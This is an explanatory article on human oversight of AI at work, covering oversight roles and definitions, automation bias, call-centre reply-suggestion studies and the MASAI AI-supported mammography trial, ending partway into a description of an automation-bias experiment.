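# Human oversight of AI at work: the people who use it, check it and are affected by it

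## The people around an AI system and what oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, police forces and public offices offer it as a safeguard, usually calling it "a human in the loop". Some laws require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. A patient or borrower who hears the phrase still does not know who the human is, what that person sees, or whether that person could change anything. Psychologists and engineers have studied such jobs for decades, at first in process plants and aircraft, and much of what they found also applies to offices.

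### One claim and the people who handle it

Suppose a city office that pays a housing benefit has bought software that scores every application from 0 to 100 for the risk of error or fraud. The company that made the software is the provider, and the office that uses it is the deployer.

Before any applications arrive, people at the provider label the data by marking old claims as sound or unsound, and the software's scores come from patterns in these labels. When a new claim comes in, a caseworker finds a score of 82 in the file, next to the tenancy agreement and the payslips. She is the user, an employee or professional who works with an AI system to do a task. The score is decision support, an output that she should weigh before she decides. She proposes a refusal, which her team leader has to approve before the letter goes out. An analyst follows weekly figures, such as the share of refusals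 in each district, and can switch the scoring off. The team leader and the analyst are both overseers, whose job is to monitor the system and to intervene. The applicant is the affected person. If he appeals, he contests the decision, and an official who may never have seen the software has to work out what happened.

One person can hold several of these positions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who is both user and overseer because she uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects its mistakes. The caseworker does the same when she disregards the 82 and pays the claim. A decision to reject or change the AI's output is called an override. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see the two roles merging in AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions instead of giving one answer.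 An agent asks its user for permission as it works, so the person who gave it the task also has to oversee it.

The people who label data are easy to forget. Mitchell and colleagues count labelling among the activities that "human in the loop" covers, but a labeller never meets the applicant whose claim goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) subcontractors whose staff train and review the moderation tools of social media companies. These workers judge violent and abusive images within seconds, often without mental health support. The EDPS thinks these conditions harm both the workers and the quality of their review.

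### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, as the team leader does. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, as the analyst does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate, and finds a weakness in each arrangement. Approving every case gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Watching for exceptions is quicker but depends on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume, but harm to an individual is discovered late. The paper proposes combining all three according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain sum or involving vulnerable people.

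*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the word "loop", tracing it to early diagrams of remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A human who can operate or reprogram that circuit is in a loop. The benefits office has no such circuit. Documents arrive from many places, a letter goes out, and the outcome does not routinely return to anyone who supplied the information. The paper also distinguishes an information loop, in which a person learns what is going on, from a control loop, in which a person normally acts. An organisation can place its staff in an information loop and let the public believe those staff have control. The paper calls this practice humanwashing, after greenwashing.

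Mitchell and colleagues find three older meanings of "human in the loop". In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning the human's feedback trains the model. A manager who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. Such terms still have a modest use in distinguishing systems that wait for a person from those that carry on until someone stops them.

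### The Dagstuhl definition

A fuller definition came out of a seminar held from 29 June to 4 July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar's official report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists experts in AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law among the participants. Gaube and colleagues published the resulting framework in March 2026. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

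Because oversight is deliberate, the organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as an overseer. If the organisation spreads the work over several people or even several organisations, each of them needs a clear task. To intervene, overseers must be able to recognise that something is wrong and have the power to do something about it. By this standard, a team leader who signs 200 refusals a day and has never sent one back may not be providing oversight.

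The group distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the software cannot read a handwritten tenancy agreement, the file goes to the caseworker, who must know enough about the claim to carry on.
- Error detection: a person recognises a wrong output and decides whether to override it. Perhaps the 82 arose because the software counted one month's wages twice.
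- Synergy: a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where human and AI together do better than either would alone.

Some simple arithmetic shows how hard synergy is. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, review removes *d* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*) new ones, so it reduces the total only when

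*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

A reviewer who reduces errors may start adding them once the software improves. In an invented example, software gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct results. She removes 60 errors and adds 45, leaving 85. If the provider improves the software so that it gets only 20 claims wrong, the same reviewer removes 12 errors and adds 49, leaving 57. This example counts all errors equally, although a family that wrongly loses its rent money suffers more than an office that overpays slightly. In practice, a reviewer might also intervene less once the software improves. Still, there is evidence of a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations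 lost performance where the AI was better than the human and gained where it was not.

Overseers also work on three layers. Real-time oversight, which includes the team leader's work, means dealing with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases and changing the model, the task or the organisation, which is closer to the analyst's work. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Each layer depends on the others. For example, a caseworker who keeps correcting the same mistake cannot retrain the model but can report the pattern to someone who can. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting these oversight arrangements, but concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact. They are most worried about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent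 harm".

### What automation does to the overseer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead to what psychologists call an error of commission, as when the caseworker refuses a claim because of its score of 82 although the payslips in front of her are in order. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when she does not look further into a flawed claim because the software gave it a low score. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more readily when they saw it before forming their own.

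The EDPS illustrates the problem using the example of Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England. In 2017 it introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool. The EDPS says that where staff rely this heavily on a recommendation, the deployer should treat the process as automated. That seems a sensible precaution, though frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias on its own, because officers should agree with an accurate tool most of the time. Stronger evidence would be how often they followed the tool when it was wrong, and the EDPS gives no such figure for Durham.

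Overseers who only watch a task also tend to lose situation awareness, researchers' term for the running picture of a task's state that people keep when they carry it out themselves. When these overseers have to step in, they first have to catch up on what is happening. They can lose situation awareness even if they do not trust the system at all.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) addresses operators' attention and skill in a single argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators had once adjusted valves and temperatures by hand. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over in a crisis.

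Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use, so even an experienced operator may have lost it after years of monitoring. Yet a takeover usually demands more skill than normal operation, because something has gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A present-day name for the loss is deskilling, the decline in a person's own ability because a machine has been doing the task or helping with it. Operators also lacked a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire one, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

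Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if an organisation installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person checking it has no clear grounds for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

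Not all of this applies to the benefits office. A caseworker with a full queue is not monitoring a system where little happens, and her work doesn't depend on precisely timed movements. But the points about knowledge and the impossible task apply fairly well to her, especially if the software settles all the simple claims and she sees only the complicated ones. Mitchell and colleagues believe that the same irony now applies to AI agents. They call the evidence "emerging", which is fair because much of it concerns other kinds of automation or relies on users' self-reports.

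### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's September 2025 paper lists twelve assumptions about oversight that organisations make but should not. The two about the technology are that a system will only operate in conditions its designers foresaw and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. A system may detect high uncertainty and still issue a score unless someone has built in a rule to prevent this.

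Seven more are about how people and machines interact. Organisations assume

- that automation leaves human judgment unaffected;
- that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it;
- that the overseer has the authority to decide;
- that human and machine together do better than either alone;
- that the overseer has workable means to override;
- that explanations of the AI's output improve oversight;
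- that oversight can make up for a defective system.

The belief in explanations is probably the most surprising one there. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", a real commitment to reducing the risk to everyone involved. Most promises of a human in the loop depend on the overseer's authority, ability and motive, and the EDPS gives an example of each one failing.

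People who oversee an AI system may lack the formal power to change its decisions, or they may have that power but face obstacles to using it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked. In Poland, advisers in public employment offices had the formal power to override an algorithm that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the category, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

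Lack of ability had fatal results in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over when necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to keep her attentive. Bainbridge's work had made such a lapse predictable. The EDPS warns against blaming only the nearest employee in such cases. It uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

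The EDPS illustrates the role of motive with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. They had the power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but many passed notices through without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

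The EDPS chose these examples to show that an assumption can fail, so they can't show how often it does. An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, provides better evidence about people's motives. Among 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from an AI without that correction. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

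Regulators and researchers call human involvement meaningful when the person has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. Without these, the person gives only formal approval. The experience of the Robodebt staff shows that even these conditions are not quite enough if the employer punishes careful checking or fails to reward it.

### The affected person

Nearly all of this research is about the overseer. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that this puts the wrong person at the centre. Ji thinks that whether a judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment with AI support is a separate question from whether the person who has to live with that judgment can understand it, question it and help to reshape it, and that the latter has received too little attention. Wilson and colleagues similarly observe that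 hardly anyone describes the subject of a decision as being "in the loop".

The charge is only partly fair to the Dagstuhl group, because the group measures oversight by the harm it prevents, and most of that harm falls on affected people. But its overseers are employees, developers and compliance officers. It treats the applicant as someone to protect, or at most as a source of reports. Banks (2026) would include more people. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, she argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. Her argument is sociological and she does not test it, but it fits the benefits office, where the applicant knows his own income and is often the first to see that the software has it wrong.

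The EDPS therefore asks deployers to provide feedback forms, anonymous reporting and clear ways to appeal, and to pass what people submit on to the overseers. Ji would object that a right of appeal usually begins too late, after someone else has decided what counts as a good result. An applicant may learn that he would have qualified with a slightly lower income and still have no way to ask whether the score measures need. That is true, but an appeal that works matters a great deal to a person who has just lost his rent money, and many processes do not offer one.

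The research on overseers and the objection to it lead to five questions about any such process, whether in a call centre, a hospital, a police station or an insurance company.

1. Who can change the result? The answer should name someone who could do it this afternoon without a manager's displeasure.
2. With what information? A caseworker who sees only the 82 can agree or guess, while one who also sees the payslips can check.
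3. In how much time? The number of cases per day often gives a more honest answer than the written procedure.
4. Under what incentives? Targets, fear of blame and the employer's own interests all affect how often people override.
5. With what remedy for the affected person? He needs to know that a decision exists, to have some way of disputing it, and to reach a person who can put it right before the harm is done.

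## Call-centre agents who get suggested replies

Many call centres give their workers, known as agents, software that drafts replies to customers. The agent reads the draft and decides whether to send it. In this section, "agent" always means a person, and a software agent is called an "AI agent". The agent is the user, the customer is the affected person, and the draft is decision support.

The main evidence on such tools comes from a 2023 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, published in its final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. *Generative AI at Work* covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company's customers were small American businesses, and half of their questions concerned payroll, taxes or access to an account. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats lasted about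 40 minutes on average, and much of that time was spent working out what was wrong.

### How the tool worked

The provider, a separate AI company, started with a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. It trained the model further on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken. It marked the chats of agents the software company considered top performers, so that the suggestions would reflect how those agents worked. The provider also trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right documents.

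During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation, based on what the customer had already written. For example, a customer might complain that he couldn't track his employees' hours on business trips. If he had mentioned that he used the premium version, which included this feature, the agent had to find the fault. If he used the standard version, he needed to upgrade. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the training data included too little about a situation, the tool offered nothing and the agent had to reply without help.

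### How a slow introduction allowed a causal estimate

The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two of the provider's employees taught these sessions, and the company had a limited number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep enough people available to customers. On average, 5% of a team's active agents had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021. For several months, some agents had the tool while others doing the same job in the same office did not.

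Simply comparing these colleagues would have been misleading. Agents who later received the tool were already solving 2.0 problems per hour, while those who never received it solved 1.7. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. If one agent improves from 2.0 to 2.5 problems per hour after getting the tool, and similar colleagues without it improve from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months, the estimated effect is 0.3. In simplified form, their equation was

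*result* = *agent* + *month* + *experience* + *β* × *AI* + *error*.

*AI* is 1 in months when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, and *β* is the effect of access. The *agent* term removes lasting differences between people, the *month* term removes anything that affects everyone, such as tax season, and the *experience* term removes the improvement that comes with time in the job. Adding the terms for individual agents and their experience lowered the estimated gain in problems solved per hour from 24% to 15%.

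This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tool. Managers chose who went first, and might have chosen people who were about to improve anyway. As a check, the economists used the date an agent's team started using the tool instead of the date she did, and found a larger effect. They also looked at a small pilot from August 2020 with randomly chosen participants. They could identify only the 22 agents who got the tool, so they compared them with other colleagues and found effects of similar size. Neither check is as good as a large randomised trial, but they make it unlikely that managers' choices explain the whole result.

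### Large gains for beginners, almost none for experts

| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats in which the agent solved the problem | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Net promoter score | 80% | almost none |

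The net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. On average, agents worked faster with no measurable loss of quality.

The gains varied widely with agents' skill and experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. With it, the least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Experience made a similar difference, even among agents of equal skill. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with over a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

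The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. The suggestions may have distracted them, or the agents may have accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. The second explanation would be a mild form of automation bias, but the study's results fit both explanations.

Chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Agents already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets. They had seldom dealt with the rarer ones, but the tool still had enough examples of them to be useful.

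### Customers' tone and staff turnover

Call-centre agents put up with a lot of swearing and abuse. The economists used software to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). After agents received the tool, the average score rose by 0.18, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. The agents' own tone hardly changed, since they were already extremely polite. Requests for a manager, which customers had made in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter.

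Among agents with less than six months in the job, the departure rate fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. This evidence is weaker than the rest because a person leaves only once, so the economists could not compare each agent before and after getting the tool. The company may also have given the tool to agents it expected to stay.

### Whose skill the tool passes on

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passes on the habits of the best agents. For example, good agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to write down as rules, but they leave a pattern in the chats. The tool shows beginners roughly what a skilled colleague would write next. Skilled agents would have written much the same anyway, which would explain why they gain so little.

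The wording of the chats gives some evidence that the tool spreads skilled agents' practices. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the tool, and the less skilled changed their writing more. Productivity also rose most among agents who followed the suggestions most closely, by about 25% compared with 10% for those who followed them least. But agents who send the same suggestions will write alike whether or not the suggestions are based on skilled agents' chats. The study didn't compare this tool with one trained on average agents' chats, which would be a better test.

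If the explanation is right, the best agents gained little from a tool that passed part of their advantage to their colleagues, since their own output did not measurably rise. Unlike the data labellers described earlier, who prepare training data as their job, these agents produced it as a by-product of helping customers. The study has no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. A top agent could therefore face a higher target partly because a tool trained on her past chats had helped her colleagues meet the old one.

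The employer could lose too. Like their colleagues, the best agents followed more suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they write fewer of their own replies, future versions of the tool will have fewer good examples to learn from. The economists found no such decline during their study. They ask whether companies should pay workers for training data, but do not propose a scheme. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This at least makes their contribution a task that an employer can recognise and pay for.

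### When the tool was unavailable

An agent who works faster with suggestions may have learned something or may simply depend on them. To investigate this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used technical failures that interrupted the suggestions for minutes to hours. They compared the length of chats during these failures with the length of chats before agents had the tool. In one failure, on 10 September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

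When the tool failed and showed no suggestions, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, they were faster. Agents who had followed suggestions closely from the start improved, but those who had often ignored them did not. Agents seem to have learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted.

This is evidence against pure dependence, but it is fairly weak. Chats during failures were 15 to 25% shorter than before the tool, while chats with the tool working were only 10 to 15% shorter. A broken tool is unlikely to help more than a working one, so the chats in those hours probably differed in some other way. The economists could also measure only speed here, because they did not know whether the agent had solved the problem in each chat. And failures of a few hours cannot show what happens to someone who has never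 done the job unaided. Unlike the operators in Bainbridge's automated plants, the agents kept practising, because they still ran every conversation.

### What one early study leaves open

The study covers one tool in one company, whose products and customer questions were fairly stable. The model dates from before ChatGPT, and today's models are much more capable. Agents followed only 38% of suggestions on average, so the results may not apply where an employer expects staff to use the suggested text. The economists measured how often agents followed suggestions but did not judge which suggestions were right, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate or a false override rate.

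The study also doesn't show what happens to jobs. By its rough calculation, the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. But better service might lead more customers to ask for help. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that overseas call-centre employment was still growing rapidly, although some companies have replaced service staff with AI.

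### Trials at Alibaba and a training tool

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a large randomised trial. In January and February 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents who had worked for less than a year on its shopping platform, Taobao. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat, and the agent could send either with one click.

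The gains were much smaller than at the software company. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. This was partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Using them in every chat was estimated to shorten chats by 4% and raise ratings by 0.18 points. Taobao's chats were also short, averaging under eight minutes, which left less time to save.

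About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules still determined which solutions an agent could offer. The assistant can help an agent explain sooner and more politely why a refund is refused, but it does not give the agent authority to grant one.

The trial confirmed that weaker agents benefit most, and it found clearer harm to the strongest. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top group also came back slightly more often. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other customers' chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant disrupted an established way of working, but they call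 this evidence suggestive. The effect sizes also warrant caution, because the results for the five groups, if weighted equally, would imply a much larger average gain than 0.04 points.

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that gave feedback on agents' past calls to guide their training. The tool reduced call-handling time by 10% at a financial services company, with larger effects for newer staff. Communication style improved more among longer-serving agents, which suggests that experts can still learn from AI when it does not interrupt their conversations.

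In August 2024, Alibaba went further and let an AI agent answer some customers directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed this trial, in which 302 of 647 workers supervised the agent's chats while still handling harder ones themselves. The supervised chats were shorter but received substantially lower ratings. Workers could usually preserve quality when they took over because of a technical problem. They did less well when the system called them in after the customer had become frustrated, and in those chats they also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Taking over earlier, on their own judgment, worked better than waiting to be called in. The supervising workers had more attention for the chats they handled themselves, and quality across all chats did not change materially. They were now overseeing AI as well as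 using it, which can be tiring, as software developers who supervise coding agents also find.

### Pace, monitoring and job quality

Reports from other call centres describe angrier customers and harder work. In an interview in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies labour relations at McMaster University in Canada, says this is because companies send customers to a chatbot first. Agents then get only the complicated questions, from people who are already annoyed. O'Brady reports that many workers take medication and that more of them need stress leave. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied did not sort chats this way, so its agents also got the easy questions.

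Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which 63.1% of call-centre workers had faced customer complaints about their employer's AI systems. Its title quotes a complaint that processing calls now takes an extra hour after each shift. An official of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, told a congressional hearing that most workers felt AI tools had sped up their work, expanded monitoring and increased stress. The union has an interest in the matter, and surveys like these do not show what the same jobs would be like without AI. They also cover chatbots and surveillance, not just drafting tools. Suggested replies may well make an agent's chats easier even if her employer's other systems make her day worse.

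Monitoring is the most direct link between these systems, because recorded chats that can train an assistant can also be used as evidence against an employee. O'Brady describes managers who use AI-generated transcripts to find every mistake made by someone they already want to dismiss, perhaps for complaining about working conditions. Even top performers make mistakes, so a manager could build such a case against anyone.

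Employers choose how to use the data, and workers seem to see it that way. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who tended to trace their concerns to managers and business models more than to the technology itself. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before most generative AI tools reached call centres, and the researchers found some participants through unions. Unions have won some limits on how employers use these tools. O'Brady mentions an agreement that forbids keyword searches of calls, and workplaces in Germany and Italy where employers may monitor teams but not individuals. About 38% of the American union members surveyed for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) said their contract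 had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. Most often, such a clause only required the employer to tell workers about the tools.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The agent can ignore or rewrite any suggestion without asking anyone. She cannot change the company's rules on refunds and other remedies, which often matter more to the customer.
2. With what information? She can read the whole conversation and consult the company's documents. But a beginner knows least about whether a suggestion is right, and the lowest-rated agents at Alibaba used suggestions in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the highest-rated.
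3. In how much time? A 40-minute technical chat leaves room to think. Alibaba's agents typically had two or three chats open at once, which makes it tempting to send a suggestion with one click.
4. Under what incentives? The software company paid bonuses for speed and for solving problems, which gave agents good reason to use a helpful suggestion but little reason to improve a mediocre one. At Alibaba, a quality bonus applied to the chats that workers handled themselves, while pay for the chats supervised in the second trial depended on volume.
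5. With what remedy for the affected person? The customer can object during the chat, ask for a manager or come back later. Although requests for a manager fell at the software company, the study has no data on how many of these customers actually reached one.

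## Doctors who read scans and examinations with AI

Many doctors use AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan or classifies a recording as normal or abnormal. The AI's output supports the doctor's decision, which affects the patient. A doctor who misses a small tumour may not find out for two years, whereas a call-centre agent often finds out within minutes whether a suggested reply helped. A hospital therefore has to follow many patients to learn whether AI improves its diagnoses.

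Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a breast cancer screening programme. Its results are some of the best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together.

### How the trial divided the work

Breast screening programmes take X-rays, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, then decide which women to call back for further tests. Sweden's standard procedure is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms.

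MASAI used AI to decide which examinations needed a second radiologist. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a commercial program called Transpara estimated the risk of cancer in each examination. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate risk and two read those with a high risk, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The program also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. About 90% of examinations went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

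This division saves a lot of work. Double reading of 100 examinations takes 200 readings. If one radiologist reads 90 of them and two read the other 10, the total is 110 readings, or 45% fewer.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. Because the groups were assigned by chance, rather than by managers as at the software company, they should have started with the same risk of cancer. However, the trial tested sorting the examinations and support during reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect.

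### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the trial's latest publication. It reports on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines its results with earlier results from the same trial, reported in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

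| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so it found 80.5% of the total. A specificity of 98.5% means that about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm, whether or not the radiologists used AI.

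The trial's main outcome was interval cancers because a higher number of cancers found at screening can be misleading. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them only leads to unnecessary treatment. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them, and many are aggressive. If reading by one radiologist had missed more dangerous tumours, there would have been more interval cancers.

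The rate of interval cancers did not rise with AI in the MASAI trial, but the trial does not prove that it fell. The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one, and decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so screening with AI passed. The interval also includes 1, so the difference could easily be chance, yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, and the gain was in invasive cancers, not in early cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue.

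AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, lists further limits. The trial took place in one country and covered a single round of screening, and less experienced radiologists might have got different results. The published results also do not show whether fewer women die.

### Why this arrangement could work

The arrangement in MASAI would succeed if radiologists made fewer mistakes with the AI than two radiologists make without it, whether or not they caught the AI's mistakes. The AI's score determined how much attention each examination received, a task that suits a machine because it can rank 100,000 images consistently. The second radiologist's time went to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

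Unlike beginners in a call centre, the readers were also specialists who could judge a mammogram without help and disagree with the AI.

Finally, the researchers measured what happened to the women, which no single radiologist could have done. At MASAI's standard rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would expect about nine interval cancers among those women. A dangerous increase of 20% would mean about eleven, and nobody would notice two more cases scattered over two years. In the Dagstuhl group's terms, measuring outcomes across the whole trial is systemic oversight, and here it provided evidence that oversight of single cases could not.

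Other screening programmes have divided the work differently. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. After Denmark's programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the rate of false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, although this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that uses the same software differently can't count on getting MASAI's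 results.

### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

Three months before MASAI's first results appeared, a laboratory experiment gave reasons to expect the opposite. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

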